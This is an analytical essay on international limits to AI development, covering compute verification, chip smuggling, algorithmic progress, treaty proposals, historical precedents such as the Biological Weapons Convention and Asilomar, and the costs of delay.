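Finding hidden data centres is the weakest part of the system. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state might manage to hide a site with 10,000 chips, and that they cannot rule out a hidden site with even 100,000.

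Records can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough search would leave about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for.

A cheat could also spread its chips over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines networks with 16 to 2,048 chips at each site, hidden behind the electricity meters of larger users. Small sites are harder to spot, but the cheat needs more of them and inspectors have to find only one. If, to use invented figures, 100 of a country's 30,000 possible sites hid chips, about 900 random inspections would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That many inspections would be feasible, but only if the state admits inspectors at short notice.

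Training a model across scattered sites is still difficult, but the methods are improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that inspectors may be unable to exempt data centres with only a few hundred chips.

Checking a known data centre is easier. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for signs of training in five-minute samples of electricity use. A day has 288 such samples, so the test will probably detect a training run eventually, even if it usually misses the run in a single sample. Most attempts at concealment fail, and those that work make training slower or less efficient.

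*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each caught half of all violations, one violation in 64 would escape all six. But a state that terrifies its researchers would weaken the whistleblower and interview layers together. The three technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined state. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start almost immediately, though nobody knows how well they would work.

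### Smuggled and rented chips

US export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real test of compute limits, and smugglers get around them. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with the controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never before acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China.

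In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, was diverting chips to China, and promised to investigate. Huang has strong legal and commercial reasons to deny wrongdoing, so his denials are weak evidence. His admission that smuggling happens is much stronger evidence, because it was against his interest.

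The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A register of chip locations would not reveal this, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. Inspectors would also need to know who was using them and for what.

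These leaks show that controls are unlikely to be airtight. But China still has far less compute than the United States, so even imperfect controls may have slowed it considerably. A treaty would also have the Chinese government's agreement to help enforce it, which export controls lack. Chips smuggled before the treaty could still undermine it, because they leave few records and anyone who later cheated would already have a stock of them.

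### Why algorithms are harder to police

Stopping the growth of compute would not stop AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. "Effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute accounts for about 60 percent of that growth, so freezing compute at its current level would leave roughly 40 percent.

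Ideas can spread without leaving a trace for inspectors to find. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model about four months after OpenAI's o1, with similar performance. CNAS says many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, which it could have acquired through distillation or from conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

To restrict algorithmic progress, governments would have to monitor researchers as well as machines. *An International Agreement* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, few enough for inspectors to interview regularly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might verify such restrictions. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate,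 and interviews are of little use if AI systems are doing the research.

Limiting compute slows research less than one might hope. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models. Researchers with only eight H100s could have developed about half of them. A quarter took almost no computation to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics.

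He counted only published experiments, so the true compute requirements were probably higher. They have also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a strict limit on compute would then slow research more.

Someone who discovers a better algorithm may also gain little from it without a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most recent gains in efficiency depend on scale. Over about a decade, algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of thousands, but for very small models the factor may be only 20. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run and improves it a thousandfold in a huge one. This dependence on scale reduces the concern about hobbyists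 much more than the concern about a state with 10,000 hidden chips.

### How long would a cheat need?

Carlsmith works out how long a cheat would take to catch a leader who has paused. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, and the cheat has a fraction *c* of the leader's compute, the time is

*h* × log₂(1/*c*).

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a cheat with 10 percent of the leader's compute needs 3.32 halvings, or about 2.2 years, to reach the leader's current capability. A cheat with 1 percent needs 4.4 years. Both fractions are realistic for a hidden site. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would have 10 percent of the capacity of a 100,000-chip training cluster, and a site with 1,000 would have 1 percent.

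The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate's uncertainty range as 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the cheat with 10 percent could need from 1.2 to 4 years.

Newer estimates vary even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.1 a year, while *From AGI to ASI* cites a factor of 6 for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a factor of several a year, possibly ten or more. The highest estimate, a factor of 60, comes from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

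| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Halving time | Cheat with 10% catches up in | Cheat with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 11 months | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The highest estimate measures how quickly the cheapest models reach a level that others have already reached, which is what a cheat would be trying to do. But in the past, followers had a steady supply of new papers to learn from and new models to copy, and a pause would cut off much of that supply. A 60-fold rate is therefore unlikely to last long into a pause, though a 6-fold or 10-fold rate might.

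A pause would also slow progress by reducing the number of experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the compute available for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. If a pause halved that rate, every time in the table would double, and the two cheats in the second row would need 4.4 and 8.9 years. Automated research would speed progress up. If it tripled the rate, they would need only 9 and 18 months. The paper's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that research labour is never the bottleneck.

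A cheat could catch up sooner than the formula suggests by training for longer. Suppose the leader's last model took three months to train and the halving time is eight months. A cheat with 10 percent of the leader's compute could wait until it could train an equal model in three months, and would finish after about 30 months. If it instead started after 11 months and trained for nearly a year, it would finish after about 23 months.

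However, if the leaders stopped while their models were still safe, a cheat that caught up with them would also have a safe model. Suppose the first dangerous system would need 100 times the leader's compute using current methods. A cheat with 10 percent of the leader's compute would then have to wait for methods that are a thousand times more efficient. That would take 6.6 years if the compute needed halves every eight months, or three years if it falls tenfold each year. A limit therefore lasts much longer if it starts well before the danger point, although nobody knows where that is.

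Growth in the number of chips can also reduce how long an agreement lasts. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader who has stopped. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years a secret effort would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Each government then has less time to respond to cheating and must pay for tighter monitoring.

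In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth this cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but an agreement that stops training while chip production continues will plausibly get steadily harder to enforce.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he doubts that this would work for decades. The slower rates in the table fit his guess well. At the faster rates, the coalition would also need to restrict research, or start its controls well before AI became dangerous.

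### A treaty between rivals

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is designed to last for decades if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The later one is much more detailed:

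- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Training runs above 10²² operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars remain legal.
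- The United States and China lead an executive council, which other states can join.
- Countries that stay out lose access to AI chips. Members can impose sanctions on a state that tries to build superintelligence and, if those fail, disrupt its project.

The limit on chips is as low as 16 because of the limit on training. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred would need less than eight months, and would fit in the container that satellites can't distinguish from any other. Inspectors would therefore miss some violations. The treaty could still work for a while, because its threshold is deliberately low and a model trained with 10²⁴ operations may be harmless. But better algorithms would shrink this safety margin by making models trained with the same number of operations more capable, which is why the treaty also needs a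 research ban.

The main objection is that the treaty depends on this ban, which is the part inspectors are least able to verify. The treaty also lets people keep using existing models, on the assumption that these can't do much AI research. That assumption was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now that AI systems do a lot of the research at leading companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models able to automate AI development would require controls on use as well as training, which would be far more intrusive. They also admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign.

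### A ban backed by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, call for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, whoever built it. Because one successful violation would be enough, they want states to be prepared to destroy a data centre that breaks the ban, even one belonging to a nuclear power. They cite the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War as evidence that humanity can make an effort on this scale.

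The threat of force is meant to make its use unnecessary, and the threat is reasonable if superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. The main objection is that the threat is much harder to justify for someone less certain of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre has a 20 percent chance of producing a superintelligence and that bombing it has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The strike removes 19 percentage points of extinction risk if superintelligence is 95 percent likely to kill everyone, but only two if it is 10 percent likely to. A government that accepts the lower figure might reasonably refuse to strike, and its rivals would know this.

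### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying to dominate the world through AI. They expect a state to sabotage the AI project of any rival it sees making such an attempt. It might start with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to try. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

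Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in this idea, because it arises from existing rivalries and requires no treaty. His main objection is that it seems dangerously unstable, because it works only until a state learns to defend its project. A state that expects sabotage also has a strong reason to bury its data centres or spread them out, which would make verification harder for everyone. Attacks on data centres would do little to stop algorithmic progress.

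Sabotage might work better as a backup to a treaty. Carlsmith suggests that treaty members could build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. A state that expelled the inspectors would then know that it could quickly lose its compute.

### The price of strict enforcement

Inspectors can monitor compute mostly by watching buildings, but to monitor algorithms they would have to watch people. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret research would be "extremely scary in itself". Baker and colleagues want to confine verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to limit such intrusion. That aim is hard to reconcile with a limit of 16 chips. A lower threshold may protect better against cheating, but it brings many more people under surveillance.

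Enforcement could also concentrate power. Carlsmith is most concerned about plans that merge all frontier development into a single project or rely on one country's military supremacy. He is less worried about national regulators, because an agency can regulate AI without developing it, just as it can certify aircraft without building them. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their comparison is fair only if the treaty's powers stay limited. To limit them, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies and giving the powers an expiry date.

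False alarms add to the risk of war. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a test that flagged two of 2,000 innocent runs after a day of observation. Even at that low rate, inspectors who applied the test afresh every day to 1,000 data centres could expect about one false alarm a day. They would need a way to investigate these alarms calmly, especially if the agreed response to cheating was an attack.

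Requiring approval for new systems could spread the methods used to build them, because a developer might have to reveal those methods to show that a system is safe. A national regulator can usually protect a company's secrets from its competitors, but an international body would employ people from rival countries. The United States would probably assume that anything it submitted would reach China, where any hidden project could use it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a leaked method that halved it would put every violator who obtained it eight months ahead of where they would otherwise be.

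States could share their methods openly, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage in algorithms. They might instead use AI systems to check a safety case without revealing its contents, although nobody has shown that this would work. Or they could approve nothing new. That would protect their secrets but leave them no legal way to build safer systems, which would give them a growing reason to leave the agreement.

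## How did earlier limits on dangerous research hold up?

Governments and scientists have limited dangerous research several times, usually with far less inspection than the proposed AI treaties would require. These cases help test a claim often made about AI, that nobody can hold back a valuable technology for long. For each limit, we can ask what it covered, who cheated or stayed out, what they gained, and what restrained everyone else.

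### The determinist argument

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, make this claim at length. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett who studied how much compute new algorithms need.)

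Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they tend to come in a fixed order and soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Advances in AI also seem to come soon after they become possible. The Mechanize founders estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

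Societies without any contact also converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years before they met, yet both had irrigated farms, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

If this is right, an inventor's restraint changes very little. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can't restrain everyone either, at least when a technology does something nothing else can. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas also make electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and states built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

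They admit that human cloning looks like an exception. But cloning would take many decades to give a country a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that limits fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, as they expect AI to do. They think the only choice is whether to hurry AI along or wait for others to build it. They would hurry, partly because they think full automation would be good for people. Their business also depends on it, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

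Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal usually makes little difference, which is a real problem for a company thinking of dropping out of the AI race. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that binds every inventor, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out the things that nobody invented for a long time. AI Impacts gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

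The Aztecs are an awkward example too. They may have been on the same path as the Spanish, but they had not reached steel or guns, and this helped to decide which empire survived. The timing of a technology can therefore matter a great deal even if its arrival is inevitable. The essay allows that delay or regulation may be possible, and people who want time for alignment research are mostly asking for delay. Luke Drago, who cofounded the AI company Workshop Labs, rejects the determinism altogether, arguing in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

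### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. An earlier British draft would also have banned research and allowed for inspections, but Soviet and American negotiators removed both provisions.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. Its leaders approved a major expansion of their weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of civilian bodies such as the health ministry and the pharmaceutical organisation Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad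 meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected a programme but did not learn its extent until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Iraq also built biological weapons after signing, and a few states, including Israel, never joined.

The Soviet Union seems to have gained little by breaking the treaty. Before the treaty, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), both superpowers had used ordinary genetic selection to make germs more virulent and more resistant to antibiotics. Soviet scientists later used genetic engineering for the same purpose. But their government could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

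Other states held back mainly because they didn't much want biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The stigma probably helped too. No state today declares that it has or wants such weapons, as the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes, even though the treaty still has no formal verification system.

A signatory hid one of the largest weapons programmes in the world for nearly two decades, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that signatures will be enough to limit AI. But the treaty had no inspectors, so the case is weak evidence of how a treaty with good inspections would fare.

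### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has inspectors, and it limits nuclear weapons, which states wanted far more. Members without these weapons promise not to acquire them. The five states that had tested them before 1967 may keep them and promise only to negotiate about disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 nine states had them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret programme while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in states that agreed to them.

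North Korea gained a lot by cheating. It is poor and isolated, but its bombs make an invasion very unlikely. This suggests that many of the states that held back gave up something valuable. Several had begun work on a bomb, including Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which protected them and could threaten to withdraw its support. The bomb was also hard to build in secret, because enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large, specialised plants.

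Nuclear non-proliferation is the best evidence that a limit can hold back a technology with a large military advantage. But it restrains followers, not leaders, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leaders, so a much closer precedent than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the American proposal of 1946. It would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, after which the United States would give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection first and American disarmament later, and the plan was never adopted.

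### Recombinant DNA

Leading scientists restrained themselves in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. They feared that bacteria carrying dangerous genes, such as those of a tumour virus, might escape and spread. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced this halt with precautions graded by risk. Researchers could do most experiments if they used secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded. It began to relax the rules three years later, as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than people had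 feared.

The known violations were minor. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. They still published first, so the episode did them little harm.

The race to produce human insulin shows how the rules could favour some competitors over others. A Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to use natural human DNA, which required the highest level of containment, and in 1978 it moved its work to a former biological weapons laboratory at Porton Down in England. The company Genentech avoided those restrictions by building the gene from chemicals, and it won the race. Its method was permitted, but this is the kind of loophole that Rohin Shah worried about in AI, where a limit slows only the developers who fit its definition.

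Asilomar worked because its limits were narrow and short. The full halt lasted seven months, and scientists knew they could resume once they had met the conditions. Most of them also depended on public grants, which gave the rules some force. A halt to superintelligence would require much more patience if no one knew how to meet the safety conditions. Asilomar's limits did nothing to stop a state working in secret. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was setting up a programme to use the same techniques in weapons.

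### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Many countries already banned this kind of editing, which passes the changes on to later generations. Chinese guidelines forbade it, but no treaty did. He also ignored a widespread view among scientists that it was much too early to try.

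He gained very little. His university dismissed him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The medical case was also weak, because doctors had safer ways to protect children from a father's HIV. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he met strong opposition. No other researcher announced the birth of a gene-edited child in the following years.

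AI Impacts considers genetic manipulation of humans a notable example of restraint because hardly any country pursues it, even though there is no explicit agreement against it and it might make a country more competitive. China's reaction to He Jiankui's work supports this, since a government that cared only about getting ahead might have protected him and funded the work in secret. But the determinists can give the same answer as for cloning. An edited child takes about twenty years to grow up, and embryo screening already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious inherited disease. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, so the restraint may not last once the technique is safer and more useful.

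### AI and cryptography in 2026

The newest case concerns AI. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws are mathematical and have always existed. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which urged a faster move to those standards on December 2.

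Reports conflict on what the government asked for. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). They said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and that Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for one (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

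If the Reuters sources are right, three rival companies stopped a promising line of research because the government asked them to, with no law or treaty requiring it. That would be good evidence that a government can restrain its own frontier developers. It helped that the field was narrow and the government had an obvious interest in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" for that reason.

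The limit does not bind anyone else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure of weaknesses but opposes slowing the research that finds them. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. People trust a cipher because many researchers have tried and failed to break it, so halting this research also deprives defenders of warnings. She cofounded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" when discussing the NSA's plans, which include security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at major findings.

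The discoveries support her view, since two companies made them separately. But both companies are American and have some of the most capable models in the world. VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. If so, a rival with far less compute may need longer to do the same, which would keep the discoveries secret for a while.

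How long it has to last depends on how fast people can switch to the new standards. One of the Reuters sources pointed out that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If this skill comes with general capability, Chinese models could do in January 2027 what American models could do in October, or in April if the gap is six months. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, but many organisations will take longer. The pause might therefore protect only the best-prepared users.

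Withholding research can also alert rivals to its importance. During the Second World War, Leo Szilard and other physicists persuaded journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission so that the research would not help Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. The companies' statement leaves out their methods, but any capable rival now knows that the weaknesses exist and roughly which systems to examine.

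The determinists' example from the 1990s, encryption software, fits this dispute less well than it seems. The US government investigated the best-known developer, Phil Zimmermann, for three years and dropped the case without charging him, though Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. More importantly, the government was trying to stop people from copying programs that already existed and cost almost nothing to copy. Finding a new attack with a frontier model still takes scarce chips and an unreleased model, so it is easier to restrict for now.

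### Did restraint last only where little was at stake?

The table sets what people gave up against how well each limit held.

| Limit | What people gave up by complying | Substitute | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Little military advantage | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Most states complied, but one superpower cheated for nearly two decades |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Security against invasion | An ally's protection, for some states | Nine states had the bomb by 2025, of several dozen that could have built it |
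| Recombinant DNA | Months of research | Safer versions of the same experiments | Few violations, and scientists soon relaxed it |
| Gene-edited babies | A slow and uncertain medical benefit | Embryo screening | One prominent violation, which the state punished |
| AI-assisted code-breaking | Early warning of weaknesses | None | Too early to judge |

In three of the four older cases, people gave up little or soon got it back, as the determinists would predict. Nuclear weapons are the exception, and also the determinists' main example. Nobody prevented the bomb, as Barnett and colleagues point out, but most of the states able to build one have chosen not to for more than half a century, including some with strong reasons to want it. A large military advantage therefore does not make adoption inevitable if a powerful state offers protection to states that hold back and punishes those that don't.

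AI Impacts notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban held back a technology that could have greatly benefited the public, but it doesn't refute the determinists, because such a vaccine would not have given its developer power over anyone.

The determinist rule is also hard to test because its defenders can explain any outcome after the fact. They can say that a limit failed because the technology's advantage was overwhelming, or that it lasted because the advantage was too small or too slow, or because a substitute existed. To make the rule useful, they would have to say in advance how large an advantage is too large to hold back. AI could plausibly exceed any such threshold, so the historical cases should make us doubt that a permanent ban would last, but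 they give much less reason to doubt a limit that only has to last a few years.

### Races against absent rivals

People have also overestimated how fast a rival was moving. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, refugee physicists reasonably feared that Hitler would get a bomb, and their fear helped to start the American project. In 1942, however, German officials decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept their programme small. American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing how little the Germans had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards, because its purpose had been to deter Germany, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

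The decision to start the American atomic bomb project looks sensible given what people knew in 1939, when it would have been reckless to assume that Germany wasn't trying to build a bomb. The failure came later, when the project continued even though the main reason for it, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. The project also helped the Soviet Union become the next rival, because Soviet spies took the design of the American plutonium bomb and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

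The "missile gap" never existed. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American officials forecast that it would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower had spy-plane evidence against it but would not reveal the flights. By September 1961, satellite photographs had cut the American estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was lower still. The United States was already ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

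The Soviet Union may have made a similar mistake about biological weapons. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a secret American campaign in the late 1960s to falsely suggest that the United States had a clandestine programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake by the United States". The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never gave up the weapons, and so encouraged the Soviet programme.

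China is a real rival in AI, with its best models only months behind. It is less certain that its government is racing to build superintelligence. Kyle Chan testified in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI, which suggests the government was not in such a race, but intentions can change quickly and a government could hide them. Good intelligence would be very useful here, provided that leaders are prepared to slow down when they learn that a rival is further behind than they thought. Boasts about AI progress could do the same damage as Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles.

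### How AI differs

AI has far more commercial value than any of the earlier technologies had when people limited them. Anthrax bombs had no commercial market, and recombinant DNA had not yet produced a drug in 1975. AI companies already sell the product that a limit would affect, and they can spend some of the revenue on lobbying. A limit on training more capable models would meet less resistance if companies could keep selling existing ones, much as Asilomar let scientists continue with safer experiments.

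The number of actors is more favourable to limits. Only a few companies in two countries can build the most capable models, and they all need scarce chips. AI resembles nuclear weapons here, since a shortage of enriched uranium and plutonium kept most states from building them. But algorithmic progress keeps making capable models easier to build, so the number of possible violators grows much faster than it did with nuclear weapons.

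AI development is only partly visible from outside. Satellites can spot a very large data centre, whereas Soviet weapons scientists could work in what looked like a vaccine factory. But a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks the same from above as one that serves customers, and photographs don't reveal algorithms. Cold War arms treaties limited missiles and bombers, which each side could count. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating those treaties.

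A single violation of limits on AI could also do much more harm. The ban on biological weapons survived massive Soviet cheating because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. If a violator built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the other parties could not discover the violation years later and carry on with the treaty.

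## What does delay cost?

Delay would do harm even if nobody violated a limit on AI development, at least if safe superintelligence could do what its advocates hope. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner. Humanity also stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other existential risks that a superintelligence might help prevent. Of these two kinds of background risk, the deaths will mostly worry someone who cares only about people alive today, and the existential risks someone who cares about all future generations.

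### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which people who want to stop AI development sometimes use. He considers only the interests of people who exist now, and sets aside exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation.

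In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. The average person has about 40 years left to live, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

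(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97 percent.

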